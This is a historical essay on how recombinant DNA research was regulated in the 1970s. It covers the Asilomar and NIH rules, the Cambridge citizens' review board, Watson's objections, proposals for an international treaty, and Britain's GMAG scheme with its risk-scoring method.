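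The bound also covers only the kinds of experiment that people did, so it does not apply to cloning the botulinum toxin gene if nobody cloned it. It assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm, which is reasonable for an outbreak of food poisoning but less so for a slight rise in cancer decades later. It also covers only accidents, whereas Grace cites reports that the Soviet weapons programme deliberately used recombinant DNA to make microbes more virulent and more resistant to antibiotics.

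### Good precautions or no hazard

A low accident rate could mean that the precautions worked or that the experiments were never very dangerous. The rate is the chance that an experiment would cause harm without precautions, multiplied by the fraction of that harm that gets past the precautions. A million experiments without an accident show only that this product is probably below 3 in a million. A rate of 3 in a million could come from a hazard of 3 in 1,000 and precautions that let through one part in 1,000, in which case the rules prevented about 3,000 accidents. It could also come from a hazard of 3 in a million and precautions that stopped nothing.

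To tell the two apart, one has to change the precautions and watch for accidents. The NIH in effect did this when it lifted most of its controls from 1979 onwards. By 1995 pupils in good high schools were splicing genes in class, and there were still no recorded accidents. Since f was then close to 1, h must have been very small for ordinary experiments.

Two further pieces of evidence support this conclusion. First, the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that he and his colleagues had retested disabled strains of *E. coli* and found the strains could survive if wild *E. coli* broke open nearby and supplied the missing nutrients. One of the main barriers was therefore less reliable than people thought when they were using it, yet nobody recorded any harm. Second, biologists learned that genes move between species in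 nature, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed in 1974. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper, recommends combining a count of zero with this kind of background knowledge when estimating a risk.

This reasoning does not extend to the most dangerous experiments, which remained restricted. Berg told Grace that people who wanted to clone "really nasty things" had to use very specialised equipment and facilities. Church gave the example of researchers who added a gene to the mousepox virus, expecting to make it less harmful, and instead made it more harmful. Precautions may well have prevented accidents in such work, but the absence of accidents cannot confirm that they did.

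For the great majority of experiments, then, the absence of accidents is poor evidence that the rules prevented any. The rules did make newcomers from chemistry and physics learn to handle germs properly, which improved safety whether or not spliced genes were dangerous. Berg and Church both counted this among Asilomar's most important results.

### Caution judged by what was known

Defenders of the rules have a reply that does not rely on the safety record. A quarter of a century after Asilomar, Berg conceded that "we overestimated the risks, but we had no data", but he maintained that caution had been sensible. Baltimore recalls in the Caltech Archives interview that, with no experience of the new molecules, "anybody's imagination was as good as everybody else's imagination". Berg told Grace that most of the signers privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but none of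 them could say that the risk was zero. A small chance of a very large harm can justify modest precautions, just as it is sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

The reply is persuasive for the pause, which was short and partial, but less so for the detailed containment levels, because some of the knowledge the scientists lacked already existed. Fredrickson later admitted that the RAC had consulted too few specialists in infectious disease, and Berg acknowledged that many of his colleagues now say "we should have known better". Grace left the question open, finding neither a strong argument for safety that the scientists clearly should have seen in 1975 nor strong evidence that they had been close to danger.

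Even if the caution was reasonable, the rules might not have contained a serious hazard. Baltimore told Grace he did not know whether they would have. Grace thought they would have helped somewhat. Halving the number of outbreaks would halve the harm from a microbe that causes stomach aches, but would only briefly delay the disaster from one that could destroy a civilisation. If the experiments had looked more dangerous, the scientists could have moved many of them into stricter grades or added them to the prohibited list. Grace doubted they would have halted most of the field on moderate evidence of danger, because many of them wanted to get back to work and keep the government out, and some believed nobody should restrict science at all.

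## Three objections to scientist-led rules

Some critics' main objection to the NIH Guidelines is that scientists kept legislators out, which defenders count as an advantage. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who helped organise the fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar, told its participants that people remember the 1975 meeting in three competing ways. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) lists these as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. Legal scholars writing around 1980 also objected that a dangerous microbe could cross a border and that no international agreement properly dealt with this risk.

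### A political question in laboratory terms

The Asilomar organisers asked only how to prevent accidents. They set aside who should own the new organisms, what an army might do with them, and whether people should alter living things in this way at all. Limiting the question to accidents also made microbiologists the people qualified to answer it. They can say how long K-12 survives in the gut, but they have no more authority than anyone else on ownership or ethics. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces this objection through the work of scholars of science and politics, including Sheldon Krimsky, Herbert Gottweis, Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut.

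Hurlbut argues that citizens in a democracy should work out together what the public good is and shape technology accordingly. Under the Asilomar approach, the people who stand to profit from a technology also define its dangers, and the public can only react. Jasanoff and Hurlbut have called for new global institutions to bring a wider range of views into such decisions. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut wrote that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust".

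Susan Wright, of the University of Michigan, bases her criticism on a detailed history of the policy. She was also a participant, having raised the alarm in 1976 about her own university's plans for a gene-splicing laboratory. Her book *Molecular Politics* compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982 and analyses how the two governments responded to the rival groups, including scientists and corporations, that wanted control of the technology. She points out that considerable scientific uncertainty lasted throughout the decade. The evidence therefore did not determine the policy, and explaining why officials first imposed controls and then removed them requires looking at who had influence.

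Some evidence supports this argument. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer both signed the Berg letter in 1974 and applied for a patent on their technique the same year. Boyer co-founded the gene-splicing company Genentech in 1976. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article for the left-wing magazine Science for the People, Park and Thacher (1977) objected that most members of the RAC were already using the technique or planning to. They quoted Sidney Udenfriend, an NIH adviser who ran a drug company's research institute, warning that if non-scientists could question this work, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things". Some researchers agreed with the critics. In a statement for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), one scientist argued that researchers could hardly trust themselves to be altruistic about their own work,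 and that the review committees needed people from outside molecular genetics and animal virology.

The exclusion of weapons from the Asilomar agenda also looks worse after later reports of Soviet weapons work with recombinant DNA, though a discussion among invited biologists in California probably would not have prevented that work.

Berg replied to the critics, in Blue and Hogan's summary, that Asilomar succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. The participants had four days and only just agreed on containment. If they had also debated weapons and human genetic engineering, they might have reached no agreement at all, and the organisers had no power to prolong the pause. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research* that some advocates of regulation wanted to use the power of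 government to suppress ideas.

Berg's reply is a good defence of one meeting's agenda, but a weaker defence of leaving mostly the same kind of people to write the rules afterwards. The scientists later conceded part of the point. In 2000 the lawyer Alexander Capron, who had spoken at the 1975 conference, convened another meeting at Asilomar, and many of the original organisers came. According to Blue and Hogan, those present agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, because opinion about biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

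### The Cambridge review board

The critics' alternative depends on whether people outside science can make such decisions competently. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, tested this in 1976.

On 8 June the Boston Phoenix, a local weekly, reported Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory under the headline "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD", and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. Vellucci was an old enemy of the university who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. Time reported his warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". The hearing took place on 23 June, the day Fredrickson issued the NIH Guidelines. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended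 the moratorium by three months.

The council also asked for a review board. In a letter to the council of the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board's members. He had considered mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also considered a panel of scientists, but the issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed about it, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He therefore appointed residents from different walks of life, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital board, and Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, became chairman.

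The board was not entirely without expertise. One member, John Brusch, was a physician certified in infectious disease.

According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977 it recommended unanimously that P3 research go ahead with extra precautions. The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then, on 7 February, voted nine to nil for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Vellucci voted for it too, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The ordinance went further than the NIH in several ways:

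- Every laboratory in the city had to follow the NIH Guidelines, whoever paid for its work.
- All P3 experiments needed at least an EK2 host and vector, although the NIH accepted EK1 for some of them.
- Nobody could carry out an experiment that called for more containment than P3 and EK2.
- Each institution's biohazards committee had to include a member of the community whom the city had approved.
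- Laboratories had to try to detect escaped host bacteria in their workers, including in the gut, and report any unusual illness.
- A city biohazards committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

Cambridge outlawed the shotgun experiment with adult monkey DNA, which the NIH would have allowed in a P4 laboratory. Containment levels for most other work hardly changed. The larger change was that companies now had to obey the rules and people outside the laboratories checked compliance.

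Scientists on both sides thought the board had done well. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report for Harvard's student newspaper, quotes praise from George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and describes the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported it, as impressed. Meselson's one reservation was that the P3 rules would have been safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes answered that the weakened bacteria added "one more caution" without much trouble to the researcher. He also acknowledged that the board had taken its extra precautions from other groups' reports. The EK2 requirement came from a University of Michigan study. The board succeeded by weighing what experts told it and choosing among their proposals, which is also how a minister or legislator usually handles a technical question.

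Krimsky called Cambridge a "singularly important counter-example" to the belief that ordinary citizens could not handle a complex technical dispute. He recalled that members of the city's review board noticed how often scientists argued from analogy or from a narrow set of data. The members also worried about harms that might take years to appear, and asked the federal government to keep a register of laboratory workers so that researchers could study their long-term health. Such a register could have revealed a slow rise in cancer.

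Cambridge tested only part of the critics' case, however, because Sullivan had asked the board only about public health. Its members wrote that the controversy raised "profound philosophical issues" beyond their remit, which they did not try to settle, and that decisions about risky research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" bioterrorism. The citizens therefore worked within much the same boundaries as the scientists at Asilomar, and reached a similar answer on safety. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, doubted that other towns could easily repeat its success, which had depended on the city manager's choice of members and on local experts willing to contradict Harvard and MIT.

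The ordinance also bears on the defenders' claim that a law would have frozen the rules, because it was binding but left an expert agency to keep its technical content up to date. It required laboratories to follow the NIH Guidelines, including later amendments, though the city's committee had to approve any NIH decision to lower the containment level for an experiment. A later version, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), still requires all use of the technique in the city to follow the current NIH rules.

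### The case that the hazards were imaginary

James Watson made the opposite objection. According to Distillations, he came to regret the pause he had helped call for, describing it as "a silly emotional response". He subtitled his article *Recombinant DNA Research* (Watson, 1977) "Imaginary Monster", and followed it with *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly* (Watson, 1978).

Watson pointed out that nobody had any evidence of harm, while the benefits of the research were already plain. Once scientists announced a danger they could neither measure nor rule out, they had no way to satisfy people who demanded proof of safety. By 1977 legislators wanted to control the research and some activists wanted to ban it. "We are in a rotten mess," Watson said. He concluded that researchers should never postpone clearly useful experiments "for fear of dangers that can't be quantified", because people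 can react rationally only to real risks.

John Tooze, the executive secretary of EMBO, worked with Watson on *The DNA Story* (1981), a documentary history of the dispute, and shared his view that the fears had been unwarranted. The pause also put Europeans at a further disadvantage, because they were already behind. In an interview quoted by Cassata and de Chadarevian, the Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann said that one person had accused the Americans of running a "closed shop". The suspicion was that American laboratories had obtained the first interesting results and would go on exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out.

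Many of Watson's colleagues came to share at least part of his view. The alarm had begun at a Gordon Conference in 1973, and in June 1977 most of the molecular biologists at another Gordon Conference publicly declared that the early warnings had been exaggerated. By early 1978 Berg agreed. Specialists in infectious disease had by then almost unanimously concluded that K-12 could not colonize a normal gut and that a bit of foreign DNA would not turn it into an epidemic germ.

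Critics of this argument noticed that scientists became more confident of safety just as Congress was threatening to regulate them. Park and Thacher linked the Gordon Conference statement to fear of government interference. But reassuring evidence was arriving in the same months, so the timing alone cannot show whether the evidence or the threat of regulation changed scientists' minds. In *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research*, a comparative legal study, Teichmann (1983) also objected to the argument that nature already makes similar combinations, pointing out that the technique was valuable precisely because it could make combinations that do not occur naturally. This is a good reason not to assume that every product is harmless, but it is not evidence that any particular product is dangerous.

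The larger weakness in Watson's moral is that it treats a risk of unknown size as if it were zero. Suppose that an epidemic would cost H, that the experiments have a chance p of causing one, that precautions remove a fraction r of that chance, and that the precautions themselves cost C in delayed research. The precautions are then worth having if

r × p × H > C

If an epidemic would do 10,000 times as much harm as delaying the research, and precautions would halve its probability, the precautions are worthwhile as long as the probability without them is above 1 in 5,000. These figures are illustrative, but in 1974 nobody could have shown that the probability was lower than that.

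The same calculation supports Watson's opposition to the containment levels that followed the pause, because p fell as evidence accumulated and each further year of restrictions added to C. His regret over the pause itself is harder to justify.

### Proposals for an international agreement

During the debate in Cambridge, city councillor Barbara Ackermann gave a practical reason for not banning the research. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes her as saying that if scientists could not do it in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Countries faced the same difficulty, because a government could make its own laboratories safe and still suffer from an accident in a country with laxer rules.

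Raymond Zilinskas's 1978 law-review article on recombinant DNA and the international system described, in Teichmann's summary, three ways disaster could happen: a microbe known to be harmful might escape, an organism made for a useful purpose might have unforeseen effects, or somebody might design one for war, terrorism or blackmail. The Biological Weapons Convention dealt with hostile use by states. For accidents, lawyers had to rely on general principles, such as the rule that a state must not allow its territory to be used to harm another, or on treaties about plant disease and nuclear fallout, which, unlike a microbe, does not multiply after it crosses a border.

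Teichmann wanted a treaty written specifically for genetic engineering, and he drew on earlier proposals, including a 1977 note in a California law journal and a 1980 article by the legal scholar Yvonne Cripps. The main elements were these:

- **Common safety standards.** The World Health Organization (WHO) would sponsor a convention on uniform standards for research. It might alternatively use its existing power to issue regulations against the international spread of disease, but member states could opt out of those.
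- **A board of inquiry.** States that had suffered harm from another country's experiments, or expected to, could complain to an international board, which could recommend remedies and order a halt in an emergency. A scientific committee would review the rules and run safety courses.
- **Arbitration.** Teichmann thought that the board and the committee would have no real power, and that arbitration was the only realistic way to settle disputes.
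- **Strict liability.** This would apply to damage that one country's experiments caused in another. Teichmann suggested putting it in a separate agreement, so that arguments about liability would not hold up the safety standards.
- **A compensation fund.** The model was a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents, which provided up to $120 million for each accident: $5 million from the operator's insurance, $65 million from the state where the plant stood and $50 million from the member states together. Teichmann wanted each country's share to reflect its research spending, patents, market position and safety record.

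He expected agreement on safety measures to be fairly easy, because the national guidelines were already so similar. Enforcement would be much harder, since few governments would let an outside body stop work on their territory.

The similarity of the guidelines can equally support the case against a treaty. If countries were already adopting much the same precautions, a treaty on laboratory standards would have added little. Maxine Singer told California legislators that after Asilomar, every country with the scientific capacity for the experiments had begun work on safety (*Testimony/California State Legislature*, 1977). A 1977 convention might also have done some harm by locking in the strict containment levels of the time. Teichmann conceded that conventions had often been too slow for fast-changing technologies, although he thought that special amendment procedures and standing technical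 committees could help.

This reply does not cover liability, compensation or emergencies. Similar laboratory rules in two countries do not determine who pays if a microbe from one causes an epidemic in the other. The lawyers had identified a real gap, but its importance depended on how likely such an accident was.

### Where the judgements disagree about the facts

Historical evidence cannot settle whether scientists ought to have so much say over their own work. But the defenders, the political critics, Watson's camp and the lawyers also disagree about what happened and why, and historical evidence can help resolve those disagreements.

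Defenders and critics disagree about why other countries adopted similar rules. The defenders' case is strongest if foreign officials examined the American and British reasoning and found it sound. If they copied the rules mainly to keep up with American science, or because they lacked the staff to write their own, the spread owed more to scientific power than to persuasion. In *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, Russell (1984) studied 32 states and 11 international organisations and concluded that well-organised scientists had kept the dominant influence over decisions. That finding fits the political critics' account, but we would also expect it if the scientists had the best arguments.

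The judgements also differ on why governments relaxed the rules. Berg and Watson both point to evidence that the hazards were small, although they disagree about whether the original caution was justified. Wright gives much more weight to industry and international competition. Knowing whether officials relaxed controls before or after they had data on a particular hazard would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

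These arguments also depend on whether laboratories followed the guidelines. If laboratories widely ignored them, the defenders cannot claim that voluntary rules worked, and Watson cannot blame those rules for much delay. Good compliance would be evidence against the political critics' expectation that scientists could not police themselves.

Finally, the lawyers' case depends on whether dangerous work moved to countries with weaker rules, whether an accident crossed a border, and whether governments found ways to coordinate without a treaty.

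## Britain's separate scheme

Britain is the easiest place to check whether other countries copied the American rules or reached their own. It had about 45 laboratories splicing genes by 1978, according to Russell. British officials announced their first working party on the subject in July 1974, before the NIH had formed the RAC. They published a code of practice in August 1976, two months after the NIH Guidelines, which could suggest imitation, but they ended up with a different kind of scheme.

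### Smallpox in London and the Ashby report

The Berg letter appeared in the British journal *Nature* on 19 July 1974, a week before *Science* printed it. On 26 July the Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which advised the government on science, announced a working party to assess the technique's benefits and hazards. Lord Ashby, a botanist and the Master of Clare College, Cambridge, chaired it. That same month the Medical Research Council (MRC), the main public funder of British biomedical research, told its laboratory directors to stop the experiments the letter had questioned. Sydney Brenner, who worked at the council's laboratory in Cambridge, recalled in an interview recorded in 1994, *My predictions of synthesising at the Ashby commission*, that this was easy to obey because he could not yet do the experiments.

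British officials were already worried about laboratory germs. In February 1973 a technician watched colleagues harvest smallpox virus at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. She fell ill on 11 March, and doctors who suspected meningitis put her on an open ward. Nobody identified smallpox until 23 March. She recovered, but two people who had been visiting the next patient died. The government then asked a working party under Sir George Godber to consider how laboratories should handle dangerous microbes. Separately, a committee under Lord Robens had begun reviewing workplace safety in 1970, which led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Act extended safety law from factories to universities.

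Huzair (2020) argues in *Risk and regulatory culture* that British regulation had its own origins in these events, and dates the first British discussions of recombinant DNA rules to 1970. That date is too early, since the Robens committee dealt with accidents at work and nobody put a spliced gene into a bacterium until 1973. Huzair's argument better explains the means Britain had available, which were a new safety law, an inspectorate, and unions that expected to be consulted. Even so, the Ashby group overlooked the new Act. It concluded that legal controls would be unreasonably difficult to introduce, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament.

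Ashby's report came out in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. It recommended that the work continue under "rigorous safeguards", with a code of practice, a central advisory service, training, and a biological safety officer in each laboratory. It did not rank experiments by risk. The Spectator (1975) found the conclusions "a tantalising blend of reassurance and disquiet", and a science journal headlined its comment "Not Good Enough". Russell criticises the report for treating safeguards for most plant experiments as unreasonable, even though engineered organisms might infect crops, and for raising the possibility of biological weapons only to say they were outside its remit.

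British ideas also reached the Americans. On 24 September, in a letter from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (1974), Brenner promised to send Berg a copy of his *Evidence for the Ashby Working Party* (1974), which the archive at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory dates to 26 September. He was looking for two experiments to mark the ends of a scale, one with no hazard and the other with every foreseeable hazard. Scientists could place all other experiments between the two and match precautions to them. Five months later the Asilomar conference adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk, and Brenner and Berg were two of the five people who wrote its summary statement. The letter does not prove that the principle came from Brenner, but a British scientist had given the Americans the idea before they had any rules of their own.

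### The Williams code

In August 1975 the education secretary, Fred Mulley, appointed a second working party to write the code. Its chairman, Sir Robert Williams, directed the Public Health Laboratory Service and had served on both the Ashby and Godber groups. He consulted trade unions, employers and government departments as well as scientists.

Russell says the Williams group's report waited three months for publication while the Health and Safety Commission, the new body that proposed safety regulations, prepared its own document. The group therefore probably finished by about May 1976, before Fredrickson issued the NIH Guidelines in June. The RAC had agreed its draft at La Jolla some months earlier, so the Williams group's members could have seen American drafts.

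The report defined four categories of physical containment and recommended that laboratories start an experiment only with the agreement of a central advisory group. Mulley accepted the report's general principles (Hansard, 1976). Scientists would cooperate voluntarily at first, and regulations under the 1974 Act would later require them to notify the group of their plans.

Scientists generally accepted the report but attacked the Commission's document, which would have required notice of any activity meant or likely to change an organism's genetic make-up. Read literally, this requirement covered making yoghurt and having children. The Commission eventually took advice on a narrower definition. The regulations came into force on 1 August 1978, almost two years after the report. A minister attributed the delay to "extensive consultation" (Hansard, 1978).

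### Who sat on GMAG

The central body was the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). Shirley Williams, Mulley's successor, announced in November 1976 that Sir Gordon Wolstenholme would chair it (Hansard, 1976). Hansard (1976) lists thirteen members on 8 December, most of them scientists or doctors. They included staff of the companies ICI and Beechams, but the representatives of employees had not yet been appointed.

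At full strength GMAG had nineteen members: the chairman, eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four people representing the public interest, and two representing management. One union, the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, had lobbied for places because it saw a chance to prevent harm to its members instead of suing afterwards. Shirley Williams later said she had been wary of appointing too many scientists who did recombinant DNA work, because there were so few of them that they would in effect have regulated themselves. The RAC, most of whose members were molecular biologists and geneticists, was open to the same objection and later broadened its membership.

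GMAG gave the political critics of scientist-led rules only part of what they wanted. The education department chose the public members without publishing any criteria. After two years it asked one of the most active, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, to stand down, although he wanted to stay and two of the other three public members wanted to leave. Meetings were private, and Huzair quotes Robert Pritchard, a British professor, complaining in 1979 that GMAG reached its decisions "with all the openness of a papal enclave". The group also considered only safety. Its representative Mark Richmond told a parliamentary committee that members had agreed early on not to consider the scientific merit of proposals or the social consequences of the science.

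A second smallpox outbreak offers some evidence on whether it mattered that scientists were in the minority. Since the Godber report, a separate Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, made up only of experts, had vetted laboratories that handled known germs. In 1976 its inspector visited a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University and overlooked the lack of an airlock, a shower and changing facilities, because he trusted the reputation of the professor in charge. In August 1978 a university photographer caught smallpox and died. The government later added trade unionists to that group too. A trade unionist might not have noticed the missing airlock, but outside members are there to prevent the kind of deference the inspector showed to a colleague.

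GMAG's mixed membership made confidentiality a problem for industry. Companies feared they would lose patents or help their rivals if they showed GMAG their plans, and the union members refused any secrecy agreement that might stop them from warning the people they represented. Under a compromise, a company could ask the chairman to treat details as sensitive. Members with a conflicting interest then withdrew, and those who saw the papers signed a confidentiality declaration. A parliamentary committee complained that this created "first and second class members".

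### The British and American rules compared

| | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | British scheme, 1976–78 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the containment | The researcher looks up the experiment in a detailed list, and reviewers check the choice | GMAG advises on each proposal |
| Physical containment | P1 to P4 | Categories I to IV, generally stricter |
| Biological containment | EK1 to EK3, with a numerical test for EK2 | No fixed levels |
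| Prohibited experiments | Six kinds | None |
| Who must comply | Laboratories with NIH money, and those that other bodies bind to the same terms | Everyone, including companies, must give notice from August 1978 |
| Main sanction | Loss of funding | Prosecution under safety law |

The Williams report assigned only a few experiments to categories, as a guide. For everything else, GMAG considered the experiment, the laboratory, and the training and experience of the staff. The working party hoped that these decisions would build up a body of "case law". GMAG could change its advice as evidence arrived, while American researchers waited two and a half years for a revision of the written code. But British scientists could not look up an experiment's category in advance in a published list. The NIH thought that central review of every experiment would be too cumbersome for a country as large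 as the United States. Britain had few enough proposals to make it manageable. By mid-February 1978, fourteen months after its first meeting, GMAG had received 102 proposals from 27 centres. It placed 31 in Category I, 40 in Category II, 27 in Category III and four in Category IV.

The physical categories did not match the American ones exactly. According to EMBO's comparison of the two schemes, which Russell reprints, even Category I required a safety cabinet or fume cupboard with a filtered exhaust. Russell considers it stricter than P2 for this reason. Category II, roughly equivalent to P3, required a laboratory away from public corridors, with its air pressure kept below that of its surroundings. Category III added an airlock, filters on all outgoing air and sterilisation of all liquid waste, and had no American counterpart. Category IV was about the same as P4.

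Williams relied less on weakened bacteria than the NIH did. His group accepted that a safer host might justify a lower category, but thought that the conditions "cannot be absolutely defined without reference to the individual experiment". British laboratories therefore needed no equivalent of the EK2 certificate, and no experiment was forbidden merely because the required strain did not exist. Britain required more expensive rooms but banned nothing outright, so neither scheme was stricter in every respect.

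### A duty to notify

In his 1974 letter to Berg, Brenner had warned that drug companies could keep their plans secret or move the work to countries without rules. The NIH had no authority over companies that took no federal money. From August 1978, British law required anyone planning a gene-splicing experiment to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, the Commission's inspectorate. The regulations extended the legal meaning of "work" so that the duty also covered research students and the self-employed. Companies could still move the work abroad, and GMAG agreed to the confidentiality compromise partly because it feared they would.

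The law compelled scientists to notify GMAG but not to follow its advice. Laboratories still had reason to follow it, because the Executive could prosecute them under the general duties of the 1974 Act, and a court would probably ask why they had disregarded the advice. By January 1979 the Executive had three specialist inspectors, who had to visit before any Category III or IV work began. Categories I and II needed no prior visit, so a researcher could turn a Category II experiment into a riskier one without telling anybody. To catch such violations, the Executive relied on surprise visits, local safety committees, and the chance that colleagues would notice when the researcher published.

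Scientists had no legal duty to notify GMAG during its first twenty months, so they submitted all of its first 102 proposals voluntarily. This is some evidence that scientists will cooperate without compulsion, although they knew a law was coming and so had a reason to get into the habit early.

### Brenner's risk scheme

The Williams code and the NIH Guidelines both based risk ratings largely on how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. Brenner had seen a problem with this in 1974. He recalls telling Ashby's group that scientists would one day build the insulin gene from chemicals and put it into a plasmid, and asking how they could judge that gene's danger by its source organism when it had none.

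GMAG proposed an alternative in *Nature* on 9 November 1978, based on his ideas. Researchers would estimate three factors for each experiment:

- **Access:** the chance that escaped organisms would enter the human body and reach tissue that they could affect.
- **Expression:** the chance that the foreign gene would work in its new host and make its protein.
- **Damage:** the chance that the protein would then harm the person.

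Cottam, an official of the Health and Safety Executive, explains in *Risk Assessment and Control in Biotechnology* how assessors used the estimates. They gave each factor a negative power of ten, multiplied the three together, and read the containment level from the result:

risk = access × expression × damage

Suppose an academic laboratory and a company each put the gene for a human hormone into *E. coli*. The academics want copies of the gene only to read its sequence, so they add none of the signals a bacterium needs to make the hormone. The company wants the hormone itself. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from GMAG.

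| Experiment | Access | Expression | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics copy the gene in ordinary K-12 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² |
| Company makes the hormone in ordinary K-12 | 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Company makes it in a severely weakened strain | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² |

The company's first plan is rated a million times riskier than the academics' experiment, although both use the same gene from the same species, so it would need a much more secure laboratory. If the company switches to a bacterium a million times less likely to reach susceptible tissue, the product falls to 10⁻¹² and it can use the same containment as the academics. The scheme calculated how much a weakened host reduced the risk, whereas the Williams code had left this to judgement. It also meant lighter precautions for much academic work and heavier ones for industry, because companies usually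 wanted the protein.

Nobody had measured most of these probabilities. GMAG asked local safety committees for approximate orders of magnitude, which a technical panel then checked. In examining the scheme, *Nature* noted tests in which people's estimates for the same experiments differed markedly but their rankings were remarkably consistent. The products of these estimates could therefore show which experiments needed stricter containment, even though a figure such as 10⁻¹² was not believable as a literal accident rate. To assign containment, GMAG needed only to agree on the right level for a few reference experiments and rank the others relative to them, much as Brenner had suggested to Berg in 1974.

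### How GMAG ended

GMAG first ran the new scheme alongside the old categories and then adopted it. Huzair, drawing on Susan Wright's history, reports that British industry opposed it and wanted parity with the NIH, and that the rest of Europe responded coolly. The unions supported GMAG's controls. In January 1979 William Henderson succeeded Wolstenholme as chairman. He promised scientists fewer delays and refused to give union members time to consult the people they represented, which Wolstenholme had usually allowed. Huzair reports that by March the criteria for categorizing experiments were very close to those of the NIH.

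A further version of the guidelines took effect on 1 January 1980, and by that July GMAG was reviewing them again, according to Hansard (1980). The government eventually decided to abolish the group. According to the minister's statement in Hansard, it did so because experts increasingly agreed that the hazards, "though real", were smaller than people had feared, and because the growth of large-scale industrial production called for different advice. After members' terms expired on 29 February 1984, an Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation under the Health and Safety Commission took over. It had representatives of employers and employees but none of the public interest.

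Other parts of the scheme lasted longer. The duty to notify remained, and The Scientist's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* describes a later proposal to extend it to techniques the 1978 regulations had not covered. The new committee still used Brenner's three factors when Cottam wrote, around 1990. The University of York has since told researchers in its guidance that a "Brenner Scheme" assessment is no longer sufficient.

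### Copying or parallel invention

Britain's initial concern about gene splicing came from the United States. The Berg letter prompted the Ashby group's work. The MRC was considering a response before the letter appeared, but it had already held private discussions with scientists close to Berg. The London smallpox outbreak helps explain why officials moved so fast, but it had not led them to ask about gene splicing.

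The two countries developed the main ideas about containment together. *Cloned Eukaryotic DNA* (Brenner, Brown and colleagues, 1975), written for Asilomar, ranked experiments with DNA from animals and plants and rated mammalian DNA, especially primate DNA, as the most hazardous. Two of the eight authors, Brenner and Kenneth Murray of Edinburgh, worked in Britain. Another, David Hogness, later led the subcommittee that wrote the RAC's first draft. If British and American rules both treated monkey DNA more cautiously than plant DNA, both countries may have taken the idea from this paper rather than from each other.

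Britain's scheme reviewed each case centrally, gave places to unions and the public, and required notification under an existing safety law. None of this resembled the American arrangements of 1976. In the interview *Scientists and social responsibility*, Brenner gives a less flattering explanation for the emphasis on workers' safety. He says that once the system was running nobody believed the work was dangerous, and that he and his colleagues steered objections towards the laboratory workforce because that was "something tangible". He was speaking some fifteen years afterwards, and the unions had their own reasons for wanting the same emphasis.

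The clearest sign that Britain followed the United States comes from 1979, when industry pressed for parity with the NIH and GMAG's criteria moved close to the American ones. But both countries had the same new evidence about K-12, so some convergence would have happened anyway.

A historian would look for arbitrary details shared by both codes to tell copying from parallel invention in the original British code. Any expert on germs would recommend filtered air, so finding it in both codes proves little. Four levels of physical containment are only slightly better evidence, because the Asilomar statement had already sorted experiments into four grades. A British test with the NIH's threshold of one surviving marker in 100 million would have been strong evidence of copying, but the Williams code set no such test. The working party's minutes and dated drafts would be the most useful documents,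 because they could show whether members had the Woods Hole or La Jolla texts and what they changed after reading them.

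## How Western Europe chose between the American and British rules

Cassata and de Chadarevian studied the minutes and letters of the European committees of the 1970s, so who read whose drafts is easier to trace on the continent than in Britain. A small group of scientists recommended the American rules to Western Europe in February 1976, four months before the NIH issued them. That summer the British code gave governments a second model, and two European organisations then advised governments differently on which to follow.

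### A committee that could only advise

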